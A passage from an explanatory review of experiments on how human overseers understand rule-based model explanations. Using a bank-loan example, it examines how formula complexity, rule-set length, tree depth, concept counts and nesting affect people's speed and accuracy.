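But the overseer has to find these steps without help from the layout of the rules. Pencil and paper would help the overseer remember intermediate results, but not decide which ones to work out. Simulation is easier because the rules lay out the steps one line at a time. Validation is often more like the guarantor question, where the overseer has to find the steps.

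People can also get around the limit by conceptual chunking, which means treating a combination of variables as one. *Planning Following Stroke* gives the example of speed, which is distance divided by time but which a driver reads from a single pointer. The pointer doesn't help the driver work out how the speed would change if the journey took longer. Similarly, a named concept such as "backed" doesn't help someone answer a counterfactual question about employment.

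### The length of the shortest formula

Relational complexity applies to a single step of reasoning. Other researchers have studied what makes a whole rule difficult, and the best-known explanation is the length of the shortest formula that expresses the rule.

Two example rules use the same three facts about an applicant: high income (H), a guarantor (G) and long employment (L). One approves applicants with at least two of the three, and the other approves applicants with an odd number of them (one or three). Each rule approves four of the eight possible kinds of applicant. Describing those four in full means stating whether H, G and L hold for each, which takes 12 mentions.

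The "at least two" rule shrinks a lot. Anyone with both H and G gets approval whatever their employment, so those two cases merge into H ∧ G. The other two cases require L and either H or G. The result has 5 mentions:

(H ∧ G) ∨ (L ∧ (H ∨ G))

The "odd number" rule hardly shrinks. Changing any single fact about an applicant reverses the decision, so no two approved cases can merge. The most that can be done is to group the cases by income, which leaves 10 mentions:

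(H ∧ ((G ∧ L) ∨ (¬G ∧ ¬L))) ∨ (¬H ∧ ((G ∧ ¬L) ∨ (¬G ∧ L)))

The numbers 5 and 10 are the Boolean complexities of the two rules. Boolean complexity counts every mention of a fact, with or without a "not" in front, but excludes the connectives.

In 1961 the psychologists Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins studied how people learn categories defined by three yes-or-no features, with four of the eight possible objects in each category. There are six types of such categories, if those that differ only by swapping features or reversing their values count as the same type. Type I was the easiest to learn, followed by type II, then types III, IV and V, which were about equally difficult, and finally type VI. In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), the psychologist Jacob Feldman pointed out that Boolean complexity predicts this order. The table gives a loan rule of each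 type.

| Type | Approve if... | Feldman's length | Shortest length |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Income is high | 1 | 1 |
| II | High income and a guarantor are both present or both absent | 4 | 4 |
| III | Employment is long and income is high, or employment is short and there is a guarantor | 6 | 4 |
| IV | At least two of the three facts hold | 6 | 5 |
| V | Income is high, but reverse the decision for anyone with both a guarantor and long employment | 6 | 6 |
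| VI | An odd number of the three facts hold | 10 | 10 |

Feldman's formula lengths for types III and IV are too high. He used approximate methods, because finding the shortest formula is computationally intractable in general, and both formulas can be shortened further. The corrected lengths match difficulty less closely. Types II and III now have the same length, although people found type II easier, and types III, IV and V have different lengths, although people found them about equally hard. The easiest type still has the shortest formula, and the hardest type has the longest.

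Feldman also ran a much broader test, with 215 people and 41 types of category defined by three or four features. Participants saw pictures of amoebas that differed in features such as the shape and number of their nuclei. For 10 to 20 seconds, the screen showed which amoebas belonged to a new species and which did not. They then had to classify all the amoebas one by one from memory.

Participants made more errors with more complex categories and fewer when the species was the smaller of the two groups. The effect of group size might explain an older finding that "and" is easier to learn than "or", since with two features "A and B" covers one combination out of four and "A or B" covers three. Complexity, calculated from Feldman's original formula lengths, and group size together accounted for about half of the variation in the results. Feldman acknowledged that unknown strategies must also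 play a part. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called the result important but noted that it covered a restricted domain and asked how far it would generalise.

### Learning a rule and applying one

The main obstacle to generalising Feldman's results to overseers is that the participants had to work out the rule from examples, whereas an overseer has it in writing. The "odd number" rule, for example, is the hardest of the six types to learn, but applying it after reading it only requires counting to three. Its formula is long only because it has to express "odd" using "and", "or" and "not".

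Boolean complexity also does not depend on how a rule is written. The bank's two ways of repairing its rules mention facts 5 and 4 times, but both have a Boolean complexity of 4 because they produce the same decisions. Someone reading the longer version still has an extra condition to check. The length of the written rule is likely to matter more to the person applying it than the length of the shortest equivalent formula.

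*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) treats the two kinds of difficulty separately. It conjectures that people can understand machine-learned rules only up to a certain size of hypothesis space, which is the number of possible rule sets that a learner would have to search. With m templates for rules, p available concepts, at most j conditions per rule and n rules, this is

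mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

With one template, four concepts and two conditions per rule, there are 4,096 possible sets of two rules and 262,144 possible sets of three. An overseer who has the rules in writing doesn't need to search through these sets. The paper defines a separate cognitive cost for applying rules, which depends on how much information the reader must process.

Many real tasks require people to find a rule as well as apply it. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, gave 260 people visual puzzles in which they had to infer a rule from a few examples and then apply it to a new grid. People had up to three attempts at each puzzle, and solved about 90% of them in a supervised experiment and about 80% in a larger online one. Performance depended strongly on the complexity of the rule. People often gave the same wrong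 answers, as the Z users did. The scores don't separate failures to find a rule from failures to apply it.

The learning studies are most relevant to overseers who work without the rules in front of them. A loan officer who reviews dozens of files a day will probably start working from memory. One who has only seen a system's decisions must guess its rules from examples, much as Feldman's participants did. By his measure, the bank's original rules should be fairly easy to learn. They depend on four facts and each appears only once, so no rule that depends on four facts could be shorter.

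## What happens to speed and accuracy as a rule set gets longer?

Algorithms such as CORELS penalize each rule, partly on the assumption that people read short rule sets better. Lage and colleagues tested that assumption by giving people decision sets of different lengths and keeping everything else the same, using a design that Narayanan and colleagues had introduced in 2018. Longer sets slowed people down but did not make them noticeably less accurate, though the accuracy result depends heavily on how the researchers ran the experiments.

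### Meals and medicines for aliens

Participants imagined a machine learning system that had studied a group of aliens. It recommended meals in half of the experiments and medicines in the other half. Nobody has beliefs about what aliens eat, so belief bias could not affect participants' answers. One rule was that an alien who is calm, or who is nodding while it is sunny, wants either spices or a combination of vegetables and grains. An on-screen dictionary listed the foods in each category, such as grains.

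Each question gave three facts about a new alien, and participants needed all three. The questions tested simulation, verification and counterfactual reasoning about the recommended meal or medicine.

One pair of experiments varied the length of the rule set, a second pair varied the cognitive chunks, and a third varied how often the alien's facts came up in the rules. For each of the six experiments, the researchers recruited 150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and analysed results from the 52 to 70 who passed a practice test. The table shows how much time each kind of complexity added to correct answers.

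| What varied | Levels | Extra time, medicines | Extra time, meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines in the decision set | 2, 5 or 10 | 1.2 s per line | 1.0 s per line |
| Terms in the "then" part | 2 or 5 | 2.4 s per term | 1.6 s per term |
| Cognitive chunks | 1, 3 or 5 | 6.0 s per chunk | 5.9 s per chunk |
| Naming the chunks | Named or spelled out | 13.0 s if named | 7.9 s if named |
| Mentions of each of the alien's facts | 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 1.9 s per mention | 0.9 s per mention |

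Going from two lines to ten added eight or nine seconds, and going from one chunk to five added about 24. The effect of repeated mentions was too small to distinguish from chance. Lage and colleagues point out that designers of decision sets have worked hard to reduce overlap between rules, and suggest paying more attention to length and new concepts.

The paper is inconsistent about the effects of lines and terms. Its text describes them as statistically significant only for meals, but in its table they are significant only for medicines. The text probably swaps the two, because a shorter version of the paper by Lage and colleagues, which covers only meals, gives the same figures for meals as the table. The inconsistency makes little practical difference, since each extra line added about a second for both meals and medicines.

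Naming chunks slowed people down, although the researchers had expected it to help. In the bank's terms, people were faster with "if there is a guarantor and employment is long, approve" than with "if backed, approve" plus a separate definition of "backed". The definitions made the rule set up to five lines longer, but at about a second per line, this explains only part of the delay. The researchers suggest that separate definitions also made the rules harder to scan. Accuracy was slightly higher with named chunks, but not significantly so.

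The type of question affected accuracy more than any kind of complexity did. People were less accurate on counterfactual questions than on simulation questions in all six experiments, and significantly so in five. In the two experiments on length, the odds of a correct answer to a counterfactual question were about a fifth to a quarter of the odds for a simulation question. If people got 95% of simulation questions right, they would get roughly 80% of counterfactual ones right. Accuracy was lower on counterfactual questions even though guessing would score 50% on them and presumably much less on simulation questions, where people had to tick the right foods or drugs.

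### Why accuracy held up

Participants knew that accuracy was their first goal and speed their second, so they could take longer over a difficult rule set. In pilot studies, Lage and colleagues found that time pressure greatly reduced accuracy, because people would rather answer as time ran out than risk not answering at all. They expect that under a time limit, the effects on speed would become effects on accuracy.

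An overseer with a queue of files is in a similar position to the people in the pilots. Eight extra lines would add about half an hour to a day of 200 files. If the bank does not allow for that time, the overseer has to make it up, probably by checking less carefully.

The practice test also excluded more than half of the recruits from the analysis, because they failed twice to answer a set of three questions correctly. Many of them were probably rushing through for the money, but some may have found rules difficult and would have struggled most with long ones. The results are therefore more relevant to overseers who have passed a similar test than to people in general.

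A ten-line rule set is also short, and participants could probably skip many of the lines. Each condition appeared three times in the rule set regardless of the number of lines, so the longer sets must have contained more conditions that were irrelevant to the alien in question, which a reader can scan past quickly. The bank's overseers can skip less, because every applicant has an income, an employment history and so on, and any new rule about these facts could apply to anyone.

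The finding on accuracy is fairly informative for rule sets of two to ten lines. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that if people were right 95% of the time with two lines, the 95% confidence intervals rule out anything much below 93% with ten. However, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) explain in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, the conference version of the study, that they wrote only one decision set by hand for each combination of length and width. Each length was therefore represented by only two decision sets, and a quirk in one of them could hide an effect of length.

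Wide rules may reduce accuracy. In both experiments on length, people were less accurate when the "then" part had five terms than when it had two. The difference would amount to a fall from 95% to about 93%, and it is not significant after correcting for the number of tests. The researchers lengthened this part of the rule because people could scan the "if" part for relevant words but had to read all of the "then" part.

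The study cannot show whether accuracy would hold up with 50 or 500 lines, even without time pressure. Each line may not keep adding about a second, since people given a very long rule set might learn to search it efficiently or give up. Participants checked only one alien at a time, so the experiments did not test validation.

### How far down the tree?

The number of lines is only a rough guide to the work of reaching an answer. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tried to measure that work directly by counting the operations a computer performs when it runs a model on a given input. Each level of a decision tree takes three operations, because the computer looks up a value, checks whether it has reached a leaf and compares the value with a threshold. In their example, an answer five levels down takes 17 operations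 and one ten levels down takes 32.

They recruited 1,000 people on Prolific, another site for online studies, and analysed the 930 who could do a simple addition and said they had really tried. Each person worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs, converted into a number between 0 and 1) and a small neural network. The models used two to five made-up numerical inputs and gave yes-or-no answers. Participants first worked out a model's answer for one set of input values and then gave its answer for a slightly different set.

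| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Chance level | 50% | 50% | 25% |

People took longer to simulate a model as the number of operations increased, and some spent more than half an hour on a neural network. They also became clearly less accurate as decision trees required more operations. Accuracy showed no clear trend within the other two types of model, perhaps because each covered a narrower range of operations or because some participants did not understand the task. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations, but only the neural networks were that large, so the difficulty may have come from the type of model rather than the number of operations.

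The result for trees is the best evidence here that more steps can mean more mistakes. It differs from what Lage and colleagues found, but the conditions also differed. Slack and colleagues kept 93% of their recruits, compared with 41% in the alien experiments, and their participants had to compare numbers with thresholds, including negative ones. The overall score of 77% also overstates how many participants knew the answer, because the questions were yes-or-no. If everyone either knew the answer or guessed, only 54% knew it.

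Changing the input did not make the trees harder, which seems to conflict with the poor results on counterfactual questions about aliens. This is probably because participants here only had to follow the tree again with the new numbers, while the questions about aliens required them to work out two answers and compare them.

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues separated the size of a tree from the depth of a question, which is the depth of the deepest leaf needed to answer it. Their trees had 3 to 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammals and reptiles. The questions had depths of 1 to 7. Sixty-nine people did the first task, and 52 of them completed all four. The participants were data mining researchers, students and other IT specialists.

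| Task | Accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Say which facts must change to put it in another class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement about a class | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Find the unusual property of a few members of a class | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

Question depth had the strongest and most consistent effect on time. Even in the classification task, deeper questions took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons. Extra leaves also slowed people down, but only when the question was not trivial. Neither had a significant effect on accuracy. Accuracy did tend to fall with question depth in every task except classification, and Piltaver and colleagues think that a larger sample would make the trend clearer. (Negating a statement had a greater effect than any of these.)

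When people rated whole trees, however, the number of leaves was what counted. It had a correlation of 0.97 with the average difficulty rating across 11 trees, and more than 90% of participants found a tree with 4 leaves more comprehensible than one with 10. People may therefore dislike a large tree that they could use perfectly well. To allow for this, the researchers propose measures of comprehensibility that take account of how deep the leaves are and can give more weight to the leaves that matter most. One is

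Σ (weight of leaf × depth of leaf)

summed over all the leaves. If the weight is the share of cases that end at that leaf, this is the average number of questions per case. The bank's tree has seven leaves at depths of two to four. If all 16 kinds of applicant were equally common, an overseer would need an average of 2.6 questions to simulate a decision. If most applicants had a high income and no recent default, it would be closer to two. A designer could therefore add leaves for rare cases at the bottom of the tree without slowing down most checks.

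This doesn't help with validation. To check the policy on recent defaults, the overseer has to look at every leaf on that branch, including those that applicants rarely reach. The closest of the four tasks is probably the last, in which people scanned the tree for something unusual. It had the lowest accuracy and the largest benefit from expertise, with 89% for data mining experts and 64% for students. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the number of leaves also matters more in this task than in the others, because people have to look through the whole tree.

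### A game-playing tree

Most of these experiments used models that researchers had designed for the purpose. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, instead tested people on a decision tree that approximates a real neural network. They trained the network to play the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man and then fitted the tree to its moves. The tree scored about as many points as the network.

Fifty people saw the tree and four situations from the game, and had to work out which move the tree would make in each. In the paper's example, feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is no more than 1.97 and feature 11 is no more than 20.08, so the tree chooses move 7. Anyone who can compare numbers can predict the tree's move from this type of explanation, but they can't judge whether the move is a good idea, so a bad rule is almost impossible to spot. The features are numbers that the network extracted from the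 screen, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that they have no explicit meaning.

The researchers recorded accuracy, response times and trust, but they present the results in charts and give no averages in the text. Every participant used the same tree, so the study could not have tested the effect of length. The size of that tree is also unclear. The printed version, which the researchers cut to three levels, begins with a test of feature 13, but the questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12.

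### When the facts are hard to establish

In all the experiments described so far, participants received the facts about each case. An overseer may have to establish them, for example by deciding from payslips whether an applicant's employment counts as long. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied how people do this as the number of facts grows.

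Their explanations were weighted sums of concepts, not rules. A system that recognises scenes might classify a photograph as a bedroom because a bed adds 4.2 points, a coffee table subtracts 1.5, and so on for dozens of objects. The researchers recruited 125 people on Mechanical Turk and divided them into four groups. Three groups had explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which concepts were present in each of ten photographs, while a computer added up the points for four possible scenes. The fourth group saw example photographs instead.

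| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Concepts present that people spotted | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Correct prediction of the scene | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

People took longer when there were more concepts, but the time they spent on each one fell from about 2.2 seconds to 1.4, which suggests that they were looking less carefully. They also missed more of what was there.

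Prediction accuracy barely changed as explanations got longer, but it was low throughout. For the groups with concepts, the prediction was the scene with the most points, based on the concepts people had marked. The researchers used only photographs for which marking every concept correctly gave the right scene, so every wrong prediction came from mistakes about what was in the picture. Each mistake had less influence on the total in longer explanations, which may be why accuracy did not drop further.

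Rules joined by "and" are more sensitive to mistakes, since one wrong fact can reverse the decision. The risk of an error grows with every fact the overseer has to establish, as with Rudin's mistyped forms, so a longer rule set can lead to more wrong decisions even if the overseer's logic is perfect.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 concepts, a limit that reflects people's preferences more than their performance. Given a choice of 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, 82% of people chose 8, 16 or 32 and only 6% chose 64, even though larger sets explained more of the system's predictions correctly. Performance did not drop sharply at 32, and people already missed more than a quarter of the concepts when there were 8.

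### Is shorter always better?

Studies disagree on whether larger models are harder to understand. In their conference paper, Lage and colleagues cite several earlier studies as evidence that larger models can be easier to understand, and one, on predicting house prices, in which people found longer models harder to simulate. They wonder whether the disagreement comes from different ideas of interpretability or from differences between models, tasks and subject areas.

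A 2011 survey by Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson is weak evidence that larger models are easier to understand. Piltaver and colleagues, who copied part of its design, describe the opposite result, that more complex models tend to be less understandable. The survey also measured opinions. Fifty students compared pairs of models but were not tested on using them. A student might well prefer a longer model because it mentions more of the things that seem relevant, and a loan officer might distrust a one-line rule that ignores income, even while being able to apply it perfectly.

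Kulesza and colleagues (2013) found that more complete explanations of a recommendation system helped people form an accurate picture of how it worked. That understanding is closer to what an overseer needs for validation than the ability to predict a single output.

*Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest evidence against brevity. A rationale is a set of words from a text meant to explain a model's decision about it. The researchers took 100 film reviews that a model had correctly classified as positive or negative, and extracted rationales containing 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the words. They asked 110 workers on Mechanical Turk to guess from these words alone whether the full review was positive or negative. For comparison, the workers also saw random selections of the same length. Nobody saw the same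 review twice, so they could not piece it together from different selections.

When shown rationales containing 10% of the words, people guessed correctly 61% of the time, compared with 63% for random words. The shortest rationales were therefore no more helpful than random words, and accuracy was not far above the 50% expected by chance. Accuracy improved with longer rationales and began to level off at about 40% of the text, whereas many earlier systems had extracted only 10% to 30%. Shen and colleagues caution that they tested only film reviews and one extraction method.

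This is consistent with the experiments on rules, because length affects rationales and rule sets differently. Shortening a rationale removes evidence. It might keep the words "life affirming" but lose the "not" before them. In the experiments on decision sets, even the shortest set contained everything people needed to answer the question, so extra lines only gave them more to search through.

Shortening an explanation can help with one task and hinder another, even at the same bank. A minimal sufficient reason is enough to verify one refusal, but it is too short for an overseer who wants to know which other applicants would get a loan. Shortening helps only if it removes material that the overseer would not have used.

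### The results side by side

The accuracy figures in this table are not directly comparable because the tasks had different chance levels and the researchers selected participants differently.

| Study | Size range | Task | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lage and colleagues, length | 2 to 10 lines | Simulation, verification, counterfactual questions | No significant change | About 1 s more per line |
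| Lage and colleagues, chunks | 1 to 5 chunks | The same three tasks | No significant change | About 6 s more per chunk |
| Slack and colleagues, trees only | Trees with 2 to 5 inputs | Simulation, then a changed input | 77% overall, falling with more operations | Rises with more operations |
| Piltaver and colleagues | 3 to 11 leaves, question depth 1 to 7 | Four tasks, from classifying to finding unusual cases | 73% to 98% by task, no significant change with size | 16 to 27 s by task, rising with question depth |
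| Ramaswamy and colleagues | 8 to 32 concepts | Spotting concepts and predicting one of four scenes | Spotting falls from 72% to 57%, prediction stays near 64% | Rises from 17 to 46 s |
| Qian and colleagues | One tree, size unclear | Simulation | Charts only | Charts only |
| Shen and colleagues | 10% to 50% of a review's words | Guessing whether the review is positive | 61% at the shortest length, levelling off near 40% of the words | Not reported |

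## Is nesting harder than length?

A designer can often shorten a set of rules by putting some conditions inside others. The bank's repaired rules take 11 symbols as two separate rules, but only 8 if "no recent default" goes at the front and everything else follows in brackets. Some explanation methods always select the shorter version. *Explainability via Short Formulas* (Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues, 2022) treats explaining a formula as finding the shortest equivalent formula, counting every input, connective and "not". Extra layers of brackets don't add to this count. If people find nested rules harder than long ones, shortening an explanation this way could make it harder to check.

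### How much length can nesting save?

Nesting can make an explanation far shorter. The most extreme example is the "odd number" rule, which approves applicants when an odd number of facts hold. This time there are four facts: high income (H), a guarantor (G), long employment (L) and a recent default (D).

Suppose the bank writes it as a flat list of if-then rules, joining the conditions in each rule only with "and". Changing any fact reverses the decision, so each rule has to mention all four facts and can cover only one kind of approved applicant. Of the 16 kinds of applicant, the 8 with an odd number of the facts are approved, so the list needs 8 rules of 4 terms each, or 32 terms in total. By the same argument, n facts need 2ⁿ⁻¹ rules of n terms each.

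The nested version works with pairs. The total is odd if exactly one fact holds in one pair, and both or neither hold in the other:

(((H ∧ ¬G) ∨ (¬H ∧ G)) ∧ ((L ∧ D) ∨ (¬L ∧ ¬D))) ∨ (((H ∧ G) ∨ (¬H ∧ ¬G)) ∧ ((L ∧ ¬D) ∨ (¬L ∧ D)))

The nested formula has 16 mentions of facts, half as many as the flat list. Doubling the number of facts makes the nested formula four times as long and adds two layers, while the flat list grows much faster.

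| Facts | Flat rules | Mentions in the flat rules | Mentions in the nested formula | Layers of "and" and "or" when nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 32 | 16 | 4 |
| 8 | 128 | 1,024 | 64 | 6 |
| 16 | 32,768 | 524,288 | 256 | 8 |

The designer could shorten the nested formula further by naming its repeated parts, but each new concept slowed readers by about six seconds in the alien experiments.

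Darwiche and Marquis (2002) compare many ways of writing formulas in *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, and call a formula flat if it has at most two layers, ignoring any "not" in front of a single condition. Disjunctive normal form (DNF) joins conditions into groups with "and", then joins the groups with "or", so it is essentially a decision set with one outcome and a fallback. Conjunctive normal form (CNF) swaps "and" and "or", so it reads like a list of requirements, each of which an applicant can meet in several ways.

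Any rule can be written in either CNF or DNF, but one version may be far longer than the other. Suppose the bank requires an applicant to pass ten checks, each with either a document or a manager's waiver. This takes ten requirements with two terms each in CNF, but 1,024 rules with ten terms each in DNF, one for every combination of documents and waivers.

Darwiche and Marquis compare forms by succinctness. One form is at least as succinct as another if translating a formula into it never increases the formula's size beyond some fixed polynomial of the original, such as the square or the cube. Neither DNF nor CNF is at least as succinct as the other, and unrestricted nested formulas are more succinct than both. For example, the flat version of the odd-number rule more than doubles in size with every new fact, so it eventually exceeds any fixed polynomial of the nested version's size.

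They also distinguish forms that people can read and write fairly easily, such as CNF, from forms that suit computers. They consider the most powerful of the computer-friendly forms unsuitable for people to interpret directly, but they do not define readability or test it on anyone.

### Eight ways to write an explanation

Booth, Muise and Shah (2019), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, tested such judgments with 25 people recruited at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who answered 60 questions each. The explanations described when a software agent would take some action while driving on a highway, sorting emergency patients or playing chopsticks, a hand game that involves adding up fingers. Participants saw a situation and said whether the agent would take the action. This is a simulation task, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. Some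 of the agents behaved badly, for example by merging left when there was a vehicle on the left, so participants could not rely on common sense alone.

The researchers translated the explanations into eight forms:

- DNF, and a version of it in which no two rules can apply at once
- CNF
- a nested form in which parts joined by "and" share no conditions and parts joined by "or" cannot both be true
- a formula that branches on one condition at a time, like a decision tree
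- three inverted forms, which apply "not" to whole groups of conditions, as in "none of" or "not all of"

All the forms tested appeared as indented lists in ordinary English. The researchers had planned to test two more, but these produced formulas so long that people in the pilot studies were unwilling to engage with them. One of the two spells out every case, as the flat version of the odd-number rule has to.

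On average, people were right 92.6% of the time, took 32.5 seconds per question and rated their confidence at 4.6 out of 5. The table shows which features had a statistically significant effect.

| Feature | Accuracy | Time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting (driving, patients or chopsticks) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Size of the formula | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Not" applied to groups of conditions | Yes | No | No |
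| "Or" between groups of "and" (as in DNF) | No | No | No |
| "And" between groups of "or" (as in CNF) | No | No | No |
| Parts joined by "or" never overlap | No | No | No |
| Parts joined by "and" share no conditions | No | No | Yes, higher |
| Branches on one condition at a time | No | Yes, slower | No |

DNF had no detectable advantage, although many researchers had assumed it was the natural form for a readable explanation. The strongest effects came from the setting and the size of the formula. The other three significant effects are doubtful because they only narrowly passed the usual threshold, and about one of the 24 tests should come out significant by chance.

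The setting probably mattered because it determined how hard the facts were to establish. Seventeen participants named chopsticks as the hardest setting, and some blamed the arithmetic or having to keep track of which player each left hand belonged to.

The study did not test depth by itself. Booth and colleagues left flatness out of the analysis because it overlapped with other properties. They also treated size as a separate factor, so their finding that form made little difference applies to formulas of equal size. Flattening a rule usually makes it longer, and the added length alone will probably slow readers down.

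Participants' comments are more informative about depth. Most picked DNF or CNF as the easiest form. Asked about a nested explanation with four layers, participants expected the nesting to slow them down but not to cause much difficulty. It was also described as "tedious but easy to follow". Some pointed out that they could stop early with DNF, and that the nested form sometimes required even less checking. For instance, if the first condition in the bank's nested rule fails because of a recent default, an overseer can ignore everything in the brackets.

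The formal properties might matter more for validation. They let computers answer questions about all cases at once faster, such as whether the bank ever approves anyone with a recent default. A computer can answer this for a DNF formula by checking one rule at a time, but no known method is fast for every nested formula. Booth and colleagues asked about one situation at a time, which is quick to calculate for a formula in any form.

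Participants complained most about "none of", which 23 of the 25 named as particularly hard. Only one mentioned "not both of". The researchers had expected "not both of" to be harder because English has a word for "nor" but none for "not both". Mental model theory predicts the same, since "neither" leaves only one possibility to picture. However, the accuracy result combines the two connectives, so it can't show whether people made more mistakes with "none of".

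### Nested conditions in program code

Many programmers believe that deeper nesting of conditions makes code harder to understand. Ajami, Woodbridge and Feitelson tested this in 2016 on 220 professional programmers, using a timed online game (*Syntax, Predicates, Idioms*). Each programmer saw up to 15 short pieces of code and had to work out what each one would print. Most of the code checked whether a number x was in one of several ranges, such as 0 to 10, 20 to 30 or 40 to 50.

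The researchers could write this check in many equivalent ways. These versions all use six comparisons and have two possible answers:

| Version | Condition for "in range" | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | (x > 0 ∧ x < 10) ∨ (x > 20 ∧ x < 30) ∨ (x > 40 ∧ x < 50) | 8% |
| Three layers | x > 0 ∧ x < 50 ∧ (x < 10 ∨ (x > 20 ∧ x < 30) ∨ x > 40) | 20% |
| Four layers | x > 0 ∧ x < 50 ∧ (x < 10 ∨ (x > 20 ∧ (x < 30 ∨ x > 40))) | 18% |
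| Tree | Divides the ranges into two groups, then divides again | 25% |
| "None of" | ¬(x < 0 ∨ (x > 10 ∧ x < 20) ∨ (x > 30 ∧ x < 40) ∨ x > 50) | 36% |

Programmers made about three times as many errors with the tree as with the flat version, a difference too large to attribute to chance. They also took about four seconds longer to answer correctly with the tree or the four-layer version than with the flat one. This looks like strong evidence that nesting makes the task harder, particularly since all the versions were the same length.

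But the versions differ in more than depth. The flat one lists the ranges in numerical order, so a reader can see the pattern and stop working through the logic. The tree starts in the middle, and Ajami and colleagues acknowledge that this jumbled order may have made it harder. The fairest test is between the three-layer and four-layer versions, which contain the same comparisons in the same order and differ by only one layer. Their error rates were nearly identical, and the difference in time (21.6 seconds against 23.7) was not significant. With only about 55 answers for each version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result suggests that much of the difficulty came from having to start with the whole span and cut out the gaps.

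The "none of" version had the highest error rate in the table, which supports the complaints from Booth's participants. Programmers made errors about half as often (18%) when the code applied "not" to each gap separately. That comparison is less certain, but designers can easily move "not" inwards.

The error rate also rose as ranges were added, from 15% to 21% between two ranges and three, and from 24% to 33% between three and four. The two figures for three ranges differ because they come from different sets of answers. Neither increase is significant after correcting for the number of tests. Taken at face value, the results show that rearranging the flat check into a tree increased errors more than adding two comparisons to it, though the figures for length come from a mixture of code styles.

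Ajami and colleagues also broke up the formulas into chains of "if" and "else", like the branches of a decision tree. Programmers they watched in person said the chains were much easier. In the main experiment, people were slightly faster with the chains but made more errors. The error rate was 17.5% for the chain equivalent to the flat formula and 8% for the formula itself. This comparison is unfair to the chains, because that chain could print any of seven digits and the formula only two, so a guess on the chain was much less likely to be right. The researchers conclude that deeply nested "ifs" are not significantly harder than a single compound formula.

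These results only partly carry over to rule-based explanations. Overseers are rarely programmers, and they have to combine separate facts about a person rather than compare a single number with a series of limits. A loan rule has no natural numerical order for nesting to disrupt, so nesting might cause less difficulty. On the other hand, overseers have less practice with brackets than programmers do. Feitelson (2023), in *From Code Complexity Metrics to Program Comprehension*, doubts that any single measure could capture how hard code is to understand, because people perceive the same code so differently, and the same objection would apply to a limit on nesting depth.

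### What if the reader ignores the brackets?

Nested formulas depend on brackets, which people without training often ignore. In *Tabular and Textual Methods for Selecting Objects from a Group* (2000), Pane and Myers studied how untrained people write and interpret expressions with "and", "or" and "not". As they describe in *More Natural Programming Languages and Environments* (2006), children and adults saw a grid of nine coloured shapes. In some problems they marked the shapes that an expression selected, and in others they wrote an expression for shapes already marked.

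The participants had several habits that conflict with logic. They took "and" to mean "or" in some contexts, as people do when they ask for "the red ones and the blue ones". They applied "not" to more or less of an expression depending on whether "and" or "or" came next. They often ignored brackets.

That last habit would be disastrous for the bank. Its repaired rule is

approve = ¬recent default ∧ (high income ∨ (guarantor ∧ long employment))

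Without the brackets, this reads "no recent default and high income, or guarantor and long employment". Because "and" conventionally binds more tightly than "or", that is the original rule, which approves some applicants with a recent default. An overseer who skips the brackets would therefore think the repaired rule still has the fault. The flat repair avoids this problem because it repeats "no recent default" in both rules, so it means the same with or without brackets.

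Indented layout may make nesting easier to follow. *Designing the Structured Search Experience*, which is about search tools, argues that brackets get lost in long expressions without indentation to show the structure. Booth and colleagues used indented lists without brackets, which may be one reason their participants coped well with four layers. Their results are therefore weak evidence that people can cope with a nested formula on a single line.

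The study by Pane and Myers is more relevant to untrained overseers than the experiment on programmers, since its participants applied expressions to cases without any background in logic. But it tested only short expressions about shapes, and although it shows which misreadings occur, it didn't measure how quickly they increase with deeper nesting.

### Separating depth from length

There is little direct evidence on nesting. Vinter and colleagues tested conditionals with a single "if", so their results don't show whether nesting matters. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer's students did worse when one implication contained another, but the nested implications also had more parts. An experiment on temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, found no effect of formula depth, though its formulas were fairly shallow. The best comparison at equal length is still between three and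 four layers of program code.

A better experiment would give people equivalent rules in flat and nested form. This alone would not be enough, because the flat version is usually longer, and a difference in performance could come from either. The solution is to add a third version that is nested but as long as the flat one. The bank's repaired rule shows how this could work:

| Version | Rule | Mentions of facts | Layers of "and" and "or" |
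|---|---|---|---|
| Short nested | ¬D ∧ (H ∨ (G ∧ L)) | 4 | 3 |
| Long nested | ¬D ∧ (H ∨ (¬D ∧ G ∧ L)) | 5 | 3 |
| Flat | (¬D ∧ H) ∨ (¬D ∧ G ∧ L) | 5 | 2 |

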